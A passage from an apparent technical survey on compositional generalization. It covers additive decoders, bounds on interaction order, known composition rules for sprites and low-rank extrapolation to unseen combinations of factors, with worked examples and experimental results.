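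Their main experiment also used two balls, in images of 64 by 64 pixels. The horizontal positions were fixed and the two heights varied between 0 and 1, but no training image had both balls in the upper half, so the support was an L shape, the unit square without its upper right quarter. Lachapelle and colleagues compared two decoders. One was a sum of two networks, one for each part of the code, and the other was a single network with the same layers. They trained each decoder from 10 random starting points on 20,000 images and measured how well the learned codes ranked the true heights, with 100 as a perfect score.

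| Decoder | Score on seen combinations | Score on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of two networks | 91.5 | 89.5 |
| Single network | 70.6 | 73.7 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images with very small errors, but the additive decoder was clearly better on the unseen combinations. It could draw both balls in the upper half in its best and median runs, while the single network drew them poorly even in its best run. The scores vary a good deal, with standard errors between 3.6 and 5.2, mostly because a few starting points led to bad runs. In the additive decoder's worst run, the learned code split into two separate regions although the true support was in one piece, and that run failed on the unseen images.

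When the balls could also move sideways, the additive decoder again recovered their positions better, scoring 92.2 against 53.9 with roughly independent positions and 99.9 against 78.1 with dependent ones. These scores measure how well the model found the components, not its images of unseen combinations.

### Two blocks and a bare diagonal

An L-shaped support is enough because it contains every value of each component while the other is held fixed. Other supports that seem just as large may not be enough.

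Let f = z₁ + z₂, and let training cover two square blocks, one with both components in [0, 1] and one with both in [2, 3]. The full product set also contains the two cross blocks, where one component is low and the other high. Suppose we add c to the first term whenever z₁ is in [2, 3] and subtract c from the second whenever z₂ is in [2, 3]. In the low block neither change applies, and in the high block they cancel.

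| Combination | True value | Model with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), seen | 1 | 1 |
| (2.5, 2.5), seen | 5 | 5 |
| (2.5, 0.5), unseen | 3 | 13 |
| (0.5, 2.5), unseen | 3 | −7 |

The model is additive and fits perfectly. Its terms can even be smooth, since they can rise or fall by c between 1 and 2, where there are no data. More examples from the two blocks do not help, but fitting a single example from a cross block, such as f(0.5, 2.5) = 3, forces c to be zero.

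The blocks fail because they have no values in common. Suppose the second block had z₁ in [2, 3] and z₂ in [0.5, 2]. The support would still consist of two separate regions, but both would contain z₂ = 0.75, and

f(0.5, 1.5) = f(0.5, 0.75) − f(2.5, 0.75) + f(2.5, 1.5),

where all three values on the right are seen. So a path-connected support is more than an additive function of known components needs. It matters more when the model has to find the components, because a code can then treat separate regions differently. Lachapelle and colleagues tested a version of the two-ball images in which the first ball could be at any height and the second only in the lowest or highest quarter. The two regions share every height of the first ball, yet the score for recovering the heights fell to 69.5.

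A support can also be in one piece and still be insufficient. Let training contain only the diagonal, where z₁ = z₂, with values from 0 to 1. The functions

z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂²

are both additive and agree on the whole diagonal, because the two squares cancel there. At (0, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. Any function h could replace the square, so the value at (0, 1) is completely open. The diagonal is path-connected but has no interior, so we can never vary z₁ alone. In the graph, each value of z₁ is joined to a single value of z₂ and nothing else.

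Widening the diagonal to a band, in which the two components differ by at most 0.1, solves the problem in principle. A chain of seen values along the band now determines f(0, 1), but it needs at least 11 values with alternating signs. On an L-shaped support, three values are enough. When the components are known, even an L made of two line segments works, although it has no interior, like the diagonal. If training includes every (z₁, 0) and every (0, z₂), then f(z₁, z₂) = f(z₁, 0) + f(0, z₂) − f(0, 0).

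### What a sum cannot express

Even with an ideal support, the prediction is right only if the true function is additive, and images often aren't additive where objects overlap. Suppose a pixel on a black background has brightness 0.8 when only object A covers it and 0.5 when only object B does. If B stands in front of A, the true brightness is 0.5, but the sum gives 1.3. Lachapelle and colleagues explain that when B moves in front of A, the part of the code that describes A stays the same. The term for A therefore still contributes the hidden pixels, and the term for B cannot remove them in just those images. Because the error occurs only where objects overlap, they left images with overlapping balls out of the experiments with sideways movement.

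Reflections break additivity in a different way. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues use the example of a purple cylinder reflected in a golden cube. Moving the cylinder changes the pixels on the cube's surface, but only if the cube is there, so the effect of one object depends on the other. An additive model that had learned the reflection from images with the cube would still draw it in the same place if the cube were removed. A model that also allows products of limited degree between the components can represent some of these effects, but it needs more seen combinations.

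Many networks designed to separate a scene into objects are not additive either. They compute a score for each object at each pixel and divide the pixel among the objects in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. Each object's share therefore depends on every object's score, which lets the network handle overlap but means the theorem does not apply to it. Lachapelle and colleagues present their result only as a step towards explaining such networks.

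Mahajan and colleagues assume additivity for a different quantity, the *logarithm of the probability* of an image given its attributes. This logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities total 1. Each term can then measure how well the image fits one attribute, such as a land bird or a water background, and an image is probable only if it fits all of them. In their simplest example, each combination of two attributes produces a round cloud of points in the plane, and the clouds for three combinations are centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Applying the difference rule to the logarithms correctly places the fourth centre at (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1).

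They use this to train classifiers, and test the method by removing one group, such as water birds on land, from the training data of standard datasets. They measure accuracy on the worst group, averaged over the choice of removed group. On bird photographs the method reached 78.7 per cent, against 43.0 for ordinary training and 77.3 for the best competing method. On photographs of celebrities, labelled by hair colour and gender, it reached 81.8 per cent, against 39.0 for ordinary training and 67.8 for the best competitor. In both datasets the three remaining groups form a connected graph, so the theory predicts that the fourth is recoverable if the assumption holds. The method was still more accurate with all four groups in training, scoring 86.0 per cent on the birds and 89.0 on the celebrities.

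## Bounding the degree of interaction between components

An additive function cannot describe a reflection, because in a reflection one object changes the effect of another. Lachapelle and colleagues suspected that restrictions other than additivity would allow other kinds of extrapolation. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved this for functions in which components also interact through products of limited degree.

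### Interaction of order 0, 1, 2 and n

Let f be a single output, such as the brightness of one pixel. An image is a list of such functions, and each must satisfy the conditions below. A component may consist of several variables, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a sprite. A derivative is *mixed* if it is taken with respect to variables from at least two components.

Interaction of order 0, or no interaction, means that at each combination at most one component affects the output, so (∂f/∂zᵢ)·(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 whenever zᵢ and zⱼ belong to different components.

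Interaction of order at most 1 is additivity, the case in which all mixed second derivatives are zero.

If the interaction order is at most 2, one component can change the effect of another, but only at a constant rate, because all mixed third derivatives are zero. In general, for n ≥ 1, f has interaction of order at most n if all mixed derivatives of total order n + 1 are zero.

| Function of z₁ and z₂ | Lowest order that fits |
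|---|---|
| sin(z₁) | 0 |
| sin(z₁) + exp(z₂) | 1 |
| sin(z₁) + exp(z₂) + 3z₁z₂ | 2 |
| sin(z₁) + exp(z₂) + 3z₁z₂ + z₁²z₂ | 3 |
| exp(z₁)·z₂ | none |

The sine and the exponential in the first four rows don't violate the condition, because each involves a single component and the condition only limits mixed derivatives. In the last row, differentiating once in z₂ and any number of times in z₁ gives exp(z₁), which is never zero.

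Order 0 is stricter than it looks, because it forces each pixel to depend on the same component in all combinations. A smooth function of order 0 is also additive, so with two components the pixel equals f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). If a small change in z₁ changes the pixel at some value of z₁, the slope of f₂ must be zero everywhere, since that value of z₁ can occur with any value of z₂. The condition therefore fails at any pixel that two sprites can both reach, and Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues note that it rules out any occlusion.

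### The formula behind the bound

The bound on the derivatives fixes the shape of the formula. For n of 1 or more, f has interaction of order at most n exactly when

f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_K(z_K) + P(z).

Each of the functions f₁, …, f_K can be any smooth function of one component. P is a polynomial of degree at most n, and each of its terms multiplies variables from at least two components. For two components of one variable each, P is c·z₁z₂ when n = 2. When n = 3, it is c₁₁z₁z₂ + c₂₁z₁²z₂ + c₁₂z₁z₂².

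Every function of this form satisfies the bound, because a mixed derivative removes each f_k, which depends on only one component, and n + 1 differentiations remove any polynomial of degree n.

For the converse, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues strip the polynomial from f one degree at a time:

1. Take any mixed derivative of total order n. Differentiating it once more, in any variable, gives a mixed derivative of order n + 1, which is zero. The derivative of order n is therefore a constant.
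2. Subtract from f a term that has this derivative. If differentiating a times in z₁ and b times in z₂ gives the constant d, the term is d/(a!·b!)·z₁ᵃz₂ᵇ. Its other derivatives of total order n are zero, so the subtraction leaves the remaining constants alone.
3. Once all these terms are gone, every mixed derivative of order n is zero, and the interaction is of order at most n − 1. Repeat the first two steps until the order is at most 1.
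4. What remains is additive, by the integration argument of the previous section. Adding the subtracted terms back gives the formula.

The function f = exp(z₁) + 3z₁z₂ − 2z₁²z₂ has order 3. Differentiating twice in z₁ and once in z₂ gives −4, and the other mixed third derivative is zero. Dividing −4 by 2!·1! gives the term −2z₁²z₂. After subtracting it, the mixed second derivative is 3, which gives the term 3z₁z₂, and subtracting that leaves exp(z₁).

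The last step of the proof depends on the shape of the region where the bound holds. It works on the whole space or a box, but it can fail on other connected regions. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues give a C-shaped example. Its spine covers z₁ from −1 to 0 and z₂ from −2 to 2. Its two arms extend to z₁ = 1, one with z₂ between 1 and 2 and the other with z₂ between −2 and −1. Let f be z₁³ in the upper arm and 0 everywhere else. The pieces join smoothly, because z₁³ and its first two derivatives are zero at z₁ = 0, and all mixed second derivatives are zero. If f were additive, f(0.5, 1.5) + f(−0.5, −1.5) would equal f(0.5, −1.5) + f(−0.5, 1.5), but the first sum is 0.125 and the second is 0.

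In this example the bound holds at every point of the region, but f still isn't additive there. The results below therefore assume the bound holds on the whole space of component values, including the unseen combinations.

### Why the unseen combinations become predictable

At z₁ = a, the slope of f in z₁ is f₁′(a) plus a polynomial in z₂ of degree at most n − 1, because differentiating in z₁ removes f₂ and lowers the degree of P by one. This slope does not depend on z₂ for n = 1, is linear in z₂ for n = 2, and is quadratic for n = 3.

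A polynomial of degree n − 1 is determined by its values at n points, and any interval of seen values contains n points. Knowing the slope on a small part of the line z₁ = a therefore determines it on the whole line. Integrating the slope from a seen combination to an unseen one, and adding the result to the output at the seen combination, gives the output at the unseen one.

Let f = z₁² + z₂ + 3z₁z₂. Suppose, as in the bump example, that both components range from 0 to 2 and that at least one is at most 1 in training. The slope in z₁ is 2z₁ + 3z₂. At z₁ = 2, training covers only z₂ from 0 to 1, where the slope rises from 4 to 7. If the order is at most 2, the slope must continue along the same line and reach 10 at z₂ = 2. The same extension works for every z₁ between 1 and 2, so the slope along the edge z₂ = 2 is 2z₁ + 6. Integrating this from z₁ = 1 to z₁ = 2 gives 3 + 6 = 9. The value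 at (1, 2) is in training and equals 9, so f(2, 2) = 9 + 9 = 18.

This bound rules out the bump A·b(z₁)·b(z₂). For any fixed z₁ above 1, the bump's slope in z₁ is zero while z₂ is at most 1 and nonzero once z₂ exceeds 1. No polynomial in z₂ can do this, because a polynomial that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere.

The same fact rules out some effects that occur in real scenes. If one object is reflected in another only when the two are close, their interaction is zero on a whole region of combinations and nonzero elsewhere, and no polynomial can match that exactly. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that only a few objects probably interact at a time in a typical image, so the order of interaction would vary between combinations. They conjecture that the theory can be extended to cover this.

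### Recovering a product term from four seen combinations

For n = 2 and two components of one variable each, the class consists of the functions

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + c·z₁z₂.

Four seen combinations are enough to find c if they form a rectangle, with z₁ equal to a or a′ and z₂ equal to b or b′. Add the values at two opposite corners and subtract the other two:

f(a′, b′) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a, b) = c·(a′ − a)·(b′ − b).

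The terms f₁ and f₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The products a′b′ − a′b − ab′ + ab factor into the area of the rectangle. Dividing by the area gives c.

With the same example function, take the rectangle with both components at 0.5 or 1:

| | z₂ = 0.5 | z₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **z₁ = 0.5** | 1.5 | 2.75 |
| **z₁ = 1** | 3 | 5 |

The alternating sum is 5 − 3 − 2.75 + 1.5 = 0.75 and the area is 0.25, so c = 3.

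A second rectangle has seen corners (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), with values 5, 11 and 9, and an unseen corner (2, 2). The additive rule would predict 11 + 9 − 5 = 15 at the unseen corner. The product term adds c times the rectangle's area, 3 × 1 = 3, which gives 18, as before.

One small rectangle determines c everywhere, so a second complete rectangle in the training data should give the same value. If the two values differ by more than noise in the data would produce, the interaction is not of order 2.

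When components consist of several variables, each product has its own coefficient. For two sprites with positions (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), order 2 allows the products x₁x₂, x₁y₂, y₁x₂ and y₁y₂, so each pixel has four coefficients. Four rectangles determine these coefficients if each changes a different pair of coordinates, one from each sprite.

### A larger class needs a richer support

For an additive function of known components, it is enough to see the two axes, that is, every (z₁, 0) and every (0, z₂). For order 2 it isn't. The functions

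z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + z₂ + 5z₁z₂

agree on both axes, because the product is zero there. At (1, 1) they give 2 and 7. Any other number could replace the 5, so the axes say nothing about c.

One more seen combination closes this gap, because any point (p, q) off the axes forms a rectangle with (p, 0), (0, q) and (0, 0), and the four-corner calculation then applies. A larger class always needs at least as much support as any smaller class it contains, because there are more pairs of functions to distinguish.

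For n = 3 there are three unknown coefficients, belonging to z₁z₂, z₁²z₂ and z₁z₂². The two axes and three well-chosen further points, such as (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), are enough to determine them. Points on the diagonal z₁ = z₂, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), are not enough, however many we use, because z₁²z₂ − z₁z₂² is zero both there and on the axes. We could add any nonzero multiple of it without affecting the fit, but the prediction at (1, 2) would change, because it equals −2 there.

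These special cases do not arise if the support contains even a tiny box in which all the variables vary independently. All the mixed derivatives can be computed inside the box, and they determine every coefficient for any n. This is why theorems about continuous components require a regularly closed support, meaning one that equals the closure of its interior.

### The theorem, and what it assumes

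So far the model has received the component values directly. If the model instead learns its own code from images, we again need h(z), the combination z after reordering and relabelling.

Theorem 4.4 of Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues covers this case for n equal to 0, 1 or 2. The true function f and the model g must both be three times continuously differentiable with a smooth inverse, and have interaction of order at most n on the whole space. The support must be regularly closed, and the model must match f on it up to relabelling, so that f(z) = g(h(z)) for every seen z. Then the same equation holds, with the same h, on the full product set.

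The theorem therefore assumes that the model has found the right components in its training data. A separate theorem gives conditions under which it will, and those conditions also restrict the interactions inside each component.

If the components are known, h changes nothing, and the proof is short and works for every n. Suppose two functions of order at most n agree on the support. Their difference is also a sum of single-component functions plus a polynomial, and it is zero on the support, so all its derivatives are zero inside the support. The mixed derivatives of order n are multiples of the coefficients of degree n, so those coefficients are zero. The same argument then removes the coefficients of degree n − 1, and so on down to 2. Because the coefficients are constants, the polynomial is zero on unseen combinations too. The remaining difference is additive and zero on the support,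 and we already know when such a function must be zero everywhere.

**Connectedness.** This last step needs the support to be path-connected. In both the preprint and the version published at ICLR, the theorem requires only that the support be regularly closed, which is not enough. In the two-block example of the previous section, a smooth additive model fitted both blocks but was wrong on the cross blocks. If the true function and that model each output z₂ as well, both have smooth inverses, so every stated condition of the theorem holds but its conclusion fails. Path-connectedness rules this out because the values of each component then form a single range without gaps.

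When the components are known, a weaker condition is enough. One small box anywhere in the support determines the polynomial. The remainder is additive, so for two components we only need the graph of seen combinations to be connected.

**Relabelling.** With an unknown h, there is a further difficulty. The model g has order at most 2 in its own coordinates, but g(h(z)) may not have order at most 2 in the true ones. For two components of one variable each, agreement on the support means that

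f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + c·z₁z₂ = g₁(h₁(z₁)) + g₂(h₂(z₂)) + d·h₁(z₁)h₂(z₂).

Differentiating both sides twice in z₁ and once in z₂ makes the left side zero and the right side d·h₁″(z₁)·h₂′(z₂). Since h₂ has a smooth inverse, h₂′ is never zero. So either d is zero, in which case the model is additive for that pixel and relabelling makes no difference, or h₁″ is zero and h₁ is a straight line.

By the same argument, h₂ is also a straight line, so the relabelling can only shift and rescale the values. For example, if h₁ adds 1 to z₁ and h₂ adds 1 to z₂, the product becomes z₁z₂ + z₁ + z₂ + 1. Each extra term contains at most one component, so g(h(z)) is still in the class and the proof for known components applies.

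For n = 3 the relabelling need not be a straight line. Suppose z₁ is always positive, the true function contains z₁z₂, and the model contains w₁²w₂. Both terms are of order at most 3, and they are equal when w₁ = √z₁ and w₂ = z₂. They also agree on unseen combinations, so this example does not refute the theorem for n = 3. But the step that made n = 2 easy no longer works, because the equation from the derivatives now contains several products of derivatives of h₁ and h₂, which might cancel one another. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues conjecture that their strategy extends to higher n, but call the necessary calculations very tedious.

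Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues nevertheless state the result for every n and describe this as the largest class shown to meet their condition. Their proof supports these claims when the components are known, but only up to n = 2 when the components are relabelled.

**Building the bound into a model.** Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues propose that one can in principle write the formula into a network, with one network for each component and a learned coefficient for each product. The bound then holds everywhere, including on unseen combinations. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues had tried this for higher orders and found such models hard to train even on toy data. One can also penalise the mixed derivatives of order n + 1, but computing them takes too much computation for large images, so both groups instead used a penalty on how many components each pixel depends on, which takes less.

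### The order depends on the coordinates

An additive model can receive a size in centimetres or the logarithm of that size without any difference, because relabelling a component's values turns a sum into another sum. From order 2 upwards, the choice of labels does make a difference.

The function exp(z₁)·z₂ has no finite order. But if we describe the first component by w = exp(z₁) instead of z₁, the function becomes w·z₂, which has order 2. Each value of w corresponds to exactly one value of z₁, so only the description of the component has changed.

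The choice between z₁ and w affects the predictions. Suppose the model belongs to the order-2 class in z₁ and fits the four combinations in which both components are 0 or 1. The alternating sum is e − 1, about 1.72, and the rectangle's area is 1, so c = 1.72. If training also contains (2, 0) and (0, 2), where the function equals 0 and 2, the model predicts 0 + 2 − 0 + 1.72 × 4 = 8.87 at (2, 2), while the true value is 2e², about 14.78. If the model belongs to the order-2 class in w instead, the first rectangle has sides e − 1 and 1, so c = 1. The rectangle ending at (2, 2) has sides e² − 1 and 2, so the prediction is 2 + 2(e² − 1) = 2e², which is exact.

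A second seen rectangle would reveal the problem. If z₁ is 1 or 2 and z₂ is 0 or 1, the calculation in z₁ gives c = e² − e, about 4.67, whereas the first rectangle gave about 1.72. The calculation in w gives c = 1 for both rectangles.

Shifting a variable or changing its unit does not change a polynomial's degree, because both are linear substitutions. Nonlinear changes of scale can raise or lower the degree, so choosing this restriction also means choosing coordinates. Knowledge of the subject can sometimes guide that choice. For example, if an effect is proportional to the area of a square, the area is a better variable than the logarithm of the side.

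The same relabelling also has to work for every output. If one output is exp(z₁)·z₂ and another is sin(z₁)·z₂, then w = exp(z₁) brings the first into the class but turns the second into sin(log w)·z₂, which has no finite order. An image has thousands of outputs, so a single relabelling is unlikely to bring all of them into the class.

Occlusion shows the same difficulty. Let p be 1 if object A covers a given pixel and 0 otherwise, and let q be the same for object B, which stands in front. The brightness in the earlier example is then 0.8p + 0.5q − 0.8pq, which has an interaction of order 2 in p and q. But p and q are specific to this pixel, and the components are the positions of the objects. As a function of A's position, p jumps between 0 and 1 when A's edge crosses the pixel, which no polynomial does.

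### Degree is not the number of interacting components

A different way to limit interactions is to limit how many components can interact at once. A function has at most *two-way* interactions if it is a sum of functions of at most two components each:

f(z) = Σ f_k(z_k) + Σ f_kl(z_k, z_l),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of components. The functions of two components may have any shape.

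A term of degree n contains at most n components, so interaction of order at most 2 implies at most two-way interactions. The converse is false, since exp(z₁)·z₂ and A·b(z₁)·b(z₂) involve only two components but have no finite order. The two-way term z₁³z₂ also has a higher order (4) than the three-way term z₁z₂z₃ (3).

For five components with 10 values each, a function with at most two-way interactions has 856 free parameters, 46 from the additive part and 9 × 9 = 81 from each of the ten pairs of components. If the values are numbers, such as ten positions, we can also count the free parameters under a bound on the order.

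| Restriction | Free numbers per output | Can training determine a pair of values never seen together? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | 46 | yes |
| Order at most 2 | 56 | yes |
| Order at most 3 | 86 | yes |
| At most two-way | 856 | no |
| None | 100,000 | no |

Order 2 adds one coefficient to the additive count for each of the ten pairs of components, and order 3 adds 30 more. Each free parameter requires at least one seen combination. For two-way interactions, the 856 combinations that differ from the base combination in at most two components are enough, and they make up less than one per cent of the table.

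The prediction then extends the difference rule by one step. With three components that take the values 0 and 1,

f(111) = f(110) + f(101) + f(011) − f(100) − f(010) − f(001) + f(000).

Adding the three combinations with two changes counts each single change twice, so we subtract each single change once. This subtracts the base value one time too many, so the last term adds it back.

The seven combinations on the right contain every pair of values that occurs in 111. Any training set that determines the output for 111 must contain these pairs. If the values a and b of two components never occur together in training, we can add any number to f₁₂(a, b) without changing any training output. With at most two-way interactions, training can therefore determine the output for new groups of three or more values, but never for a new pair. If there are only two components, the two-way class contains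 every function.

A bound on the order can determine the output for unseen pairs because it relates the values of a component to one another. For example, position 3 lies between positions 2 and 4, and the bound limits how the effect can change across them. Words and object categories have no such scale, so for them it usually makes more sense to limit the number of interacting components. If adjectives and nouns are then allowed to interact freely, the training data must include every adjective–noun pair that matters.

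## Other restrictions that fix the unseen combinations

A bound on the order of interaction cannot describe occlusion, but we know exactly how two sprites combine. Each pixel shows the front sprite where there is one and the back sprite elsewhere. This rule can replace the bound. In other problems, we know other things, which lead to different restrictions and different requirements for the training data.

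### A known rule of composition

Wiedemer and colleagues write the true function as

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂), …, φ_K(z_K)).

Each *component function* φₖ turns the value of one component into an intermediate result, such as a picture of one sprite on its own canvas. The *composition function* C combines these results into the output. If C is a sum, f is additive, but C can be much more complicated. The model must use the same C as the true function, so it only learns the component functions, which can be any differentiable functions.

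Every function fits this form, because each φₖ can return its input unchanged and C can compute the whole function. The restriction therefore comes entirely from knowing C.

Every value a component takes at test time must appear somewhere in training, which holds by definition on the full product set. Training must also show every part of each intermediate result, a condition that Wiedemer and colleagues call *sufficient support*. Let ∂C/∂φₖ be the matrix of partial derivatives of C's outputs with respect to the M numbers that φₖ returns. For every value of component k, there must be a finite set of seen combinations that contain this value and whose matrices sum to a matrix of rank M. If C is a sum, each matrix is the identity, which has rank M, so one combination is enough.

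When sprites overlap, the matrix for the back sprite has a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each pixel behind the front sprite, so a single image gives no information about the hidden part. Several images with the same back sprite and the front sprite in different places can together show all of the back sprite. This is why Wiedemer and colleagues used two base forms of the front sprite. In the small version with 18 values per sprite, the second base form raises the support from 35 images to 18 × 2 + 16 = 52. A narrow diagonal support, in which both sprites always sit in nearly the same place, fails because the front sprite always covers part of the back one.

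The theorem covers a model that shares C with the true function and fits it exactly on a support that meets both conditions. The true and learned component functions must also agree at one seen combination. The model is then correct on the full product set. The proof recovers the component functions from their slopes:

1. By the chain rule, the slope of f in zₖ is ∂C/∂φₖ times the slope of φₖ. The training outputs give the slope of f, and we know C. Where the matrix has rank M, we can solve for the slope of φₖ.
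2. If one combination leaves some pixels hidden, we add the equations for several combinations with the same zₖ. The slope of φₖ is the same in all of them.
3. The matrices depend on the component functions themselves, so the result is a system of differential equations. With smooth functions and a known starting point, it has only one solution.
4. An unseen combination contains only seen component values, so we know every φₖ(zₖ) and can apply C.

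Wiedemer and colleagues regard the starting point as a technicality, since their networks generalised without one. For some rules, however, it matters. Let m(t) = max(0, t − 1.5)² and

C(a, b) = a + b + 160·m(a)·m(b).

Both components range from 0 to 2, and in training at least one of them is at most 1. The true component functions return z₁ and z₂, while the model's return z₁ + 0.4 and z₂ − 0.4. On the training combinations, the product of the two m terms is zero for both the true function and the model, so both output z₁ + z₂. At (2, 2) the true output is 14 and the model's is 5.3. Knowing the values of the true component functions at one combination would rule out this shift.

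### The sprite experiments

In the compositional network, each sprite has its own subnetwork, which turns the sprite's five numbers (two for position, and one each for shape, size and colour) into a 64 by 64 colour canvas. The comparison network is a single network of the same type that takes all ten numbers and has about as many weights in total.

Gradient descent has trouble with a rule that switches abruptly between sprites, so Wiedemer and colleagues used a soft version. If p₁ and p₂ are the values of the two canvases at a pixel and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), the output is σ(p₁)·p₁ + σ(−p₁)·p₂. Where p₁ is very negative, the first term vanishes and the output is p₂. The front sprite is slightly transparent under this rule. To show brightness 0.8 against black, p₁ must be about 1.07, and then about a quarter of p₂ shows through. This causes small errors in some images with overlapping sprites.

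The scores are R², averaged over five runs.

| Training set | Network | Seen combinations | All combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sprite in a base form | Single | 0.948 | −0.500 |
| One sprite in a base form | Compositional | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Wide diagonal | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.945 |
| Base forms, with a gap in one position | Compositional | 0.954 | 0.895 |

The first row is the failure described in the section on smoothness, and building in the rule of composition removed it. The wide diagonal worked because the sprites could move far enough apart for every part of the back sprite to appear. In the run with a gap, the first sprite's horizontal position was never between 0.14 and 0.46 in training, and the errors were concentrated in that range. The theorem does not cover values that are unseen in training. With a narrow diagonal, the score over all combinations fell to 0.589 and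 varied widely between runs.

One run succeeded even though the theorem does not apply to it. In it, each subnetwork also returned an opacity for every pixel, and the program overlaid the canvases by alpha compositing, the standard formula for partly transparent images. No support can meet the rank condition here, because changing the colour of a fully transparent pixel has no effect, and neither does changing the opacity of a black pixel on a black background. The network still scored 0.979 over all combinations, the best result of the series. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that a weaker condition might be enough.

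A weaker condition alone cannot explain why this run generalised. Most values of the front sprite occurred in training only with the back sprite in its base form. Where neither sprite covers a pixel, the image is the same whether the front canvas is transparent or opaque black there. If the back sprite moves to that pixel, the images differ, because the opaque canvas hides the sprite. Some models with the correct rule therefore fit the training images but fail on unseen ones, and this run happened to produce a model that gets the unseen images right.

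The rule also has to be right for values that never appeared together in training. If two liquids react only when mixed, a rule learned from each liquid alone would miss the reaction. Wiedemer and colleagues consider C approximately known for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but not for language. They also note that further knowledge reduces the data needed. For instance, if all sprites share one component function, a much smaller support is enough.

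### Chosen interactions between probabilities

A known rule can apply to probabilities instead of outputs. The classifiers for birds and backgrounds in an earlier section treated the logarithm of an image's probability as a sum with one term per attribute. Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, extend this to any chosen set of interactions. Suppose m attributes can each be on or off, and S is the set of those that are on. The attributes affect the probability of a hidden state c, and the observation depends only on c. The assumption is

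log p(c | S) = Σ h_T(c) − log Z(S),

where the sum runs over the groups T in a fixed list H whose attributes are all on, and Z(S) makes the probabilities total 1. If H contains a group, it must also contain all the group's subsets, including the empty one.

Training on exactly the combinations in H then determines the distribution for all 2ᵐ combinations. If m is 10 and any two attributes may interact, H has 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 members out of 1,024. If we know that only three particular pairs interact, H has 14 members, and the other 42 pairs don't need to occur in training. The prediction uses the same adding and subtracting as the formula for f(111) in the previous section, applied to logarithms.

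In return, every hidden state must have a positive probability density under every combination, so no attribute may make a state impossible. The map from hidden states to observations must also be one-to-one. Training on more combinations than H contains provides extra ones for checking the list of interactions.

### Low rank

Sometimes we know that two components interact in only a few ways without knowing what those ways are. A function has rank at most r if it is a sum of r products:

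f(a, b) = u₁(a)·v₁(b) + … + u_r(a)·v_r(b).

The functions u and v can have any shape, and the values can be words or numbers. Every additive function has rank at most 2, because u(a) + v(b) = u(a)·1 + 1·v(b). The function exp(z₁)·z₂ has rank 1, even though it has no finite order of interaction.

Occlusion also has low rank. The pixel formula from the previous section, 0.8p + 0.5q − 0.8pq, equals 0.8p·(1 − q) + 0.5·q. Since p depends only on the back object and q only on the front one, this is a sum of two products, each with one factor for the back object and one for the front.

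In the following table of rank 2, one cell is missing.

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **a2** | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **a3** | 4 | 3 | ? |

In rows a1 and a2, column b3 equals column b1 plus twice column b2. Rank 2 forces the same relation in row a3, so the missing cell is 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The additive rule would give 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 starting from the corner (a1, b1) and 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 starting from (a2, b2). These values differ, so the table is not additive.

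In general, we divide the rows and columns into two groups each, so that the table has four blocks. Training covers M₁₁, M₁₂ and M₂₁ but not M₂₂. Write U₁, U₂ for the values of u on the two groups of rows, and V₁, V₂ for the values of v on the two groups of columns. Then M₁₁ = U₁V₁ᵀ, and likewise for the other blocks. If M₁₁ is an r × r block of rank r, we can invert it, and

M₂₁·M₁₁⁻¹·M₁₂ = U₂V₁ᵀ·(U₁V₁ᵀ)⁻¹·U₁V₂ᵀ = U₂V₂ᵀ = M₂₂.

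With r = 1, this is the calculation 3 × 2 / 1 = 6 from the first two-by-two table. If M₁₁ is larger than r × r, it is enough for some r of its rows and r of its columns to form an invertible block.

M₁₁, the block that training covers completely, must have rank r as well as being large enough. If all eight seen cells of the three-by-three table were 1, the ninth could be any number without raising the rank above 2, because the second product could be zero everywhere except in the missing cell. Whether the unseen combinations are determined therefore depends on the true function as well as the support, whereas for additive functions it depends on the support alone.

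The smooth bump A·b(z₁)·b(z₂) from the section on smoothness is a single product. On the L-shaped support, a model limited to two products cannot add it to z₁ + z₂, which already uses both, but a model allowed three can add it without changing any training output. Setting the rank limit higher than the target needs is therefore unsafe, since any spare product can put an arbitrary error in the missing block.

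For the sprites, assuming low rank requires more data than knowing the rule. At each pixel, M₁₁ has rank 2 only if the back sprite covers the pixel in some rows but not others, and the front sprite covers it in some columns but not others. Two base forms cannot provide this for every pixel of the canvas.

Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, extend the argument from tables to general inputs and noisy outputs. They assume that training covers three of the four blocks and that every direction in which u or v varies in the new block also occurs, to a comparable degree, in the first. Earlier work on such gaps needed an exact low rank or a sharp drop in importance between the main products and the rest, but in real data the decline is usually gradual. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the error on the missing block still goes to zero if the i-th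 product's importance falls at least as fast as 1/i^(1+γ) for some γ above 0. This requires a two-stage training procedure that keeps poorly determined products out of the learned model. Ordinary one-stage training has a guarantee only for γ above 3, and only if such products don't arise.

Low rank can also help with unseen values, which most of these theories do not address. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) describes a new input x by a training input x′, called the anchor, and the difference Δ = x − x′. Suppose sprites in training are between 10 and 40 pixels wide and we need the output for a width of 60. We can choose the anchor 35 and the difference 25. Training contains the width 35 and differences of 25, for example between 10 and 35, but not this anchor and difference together.

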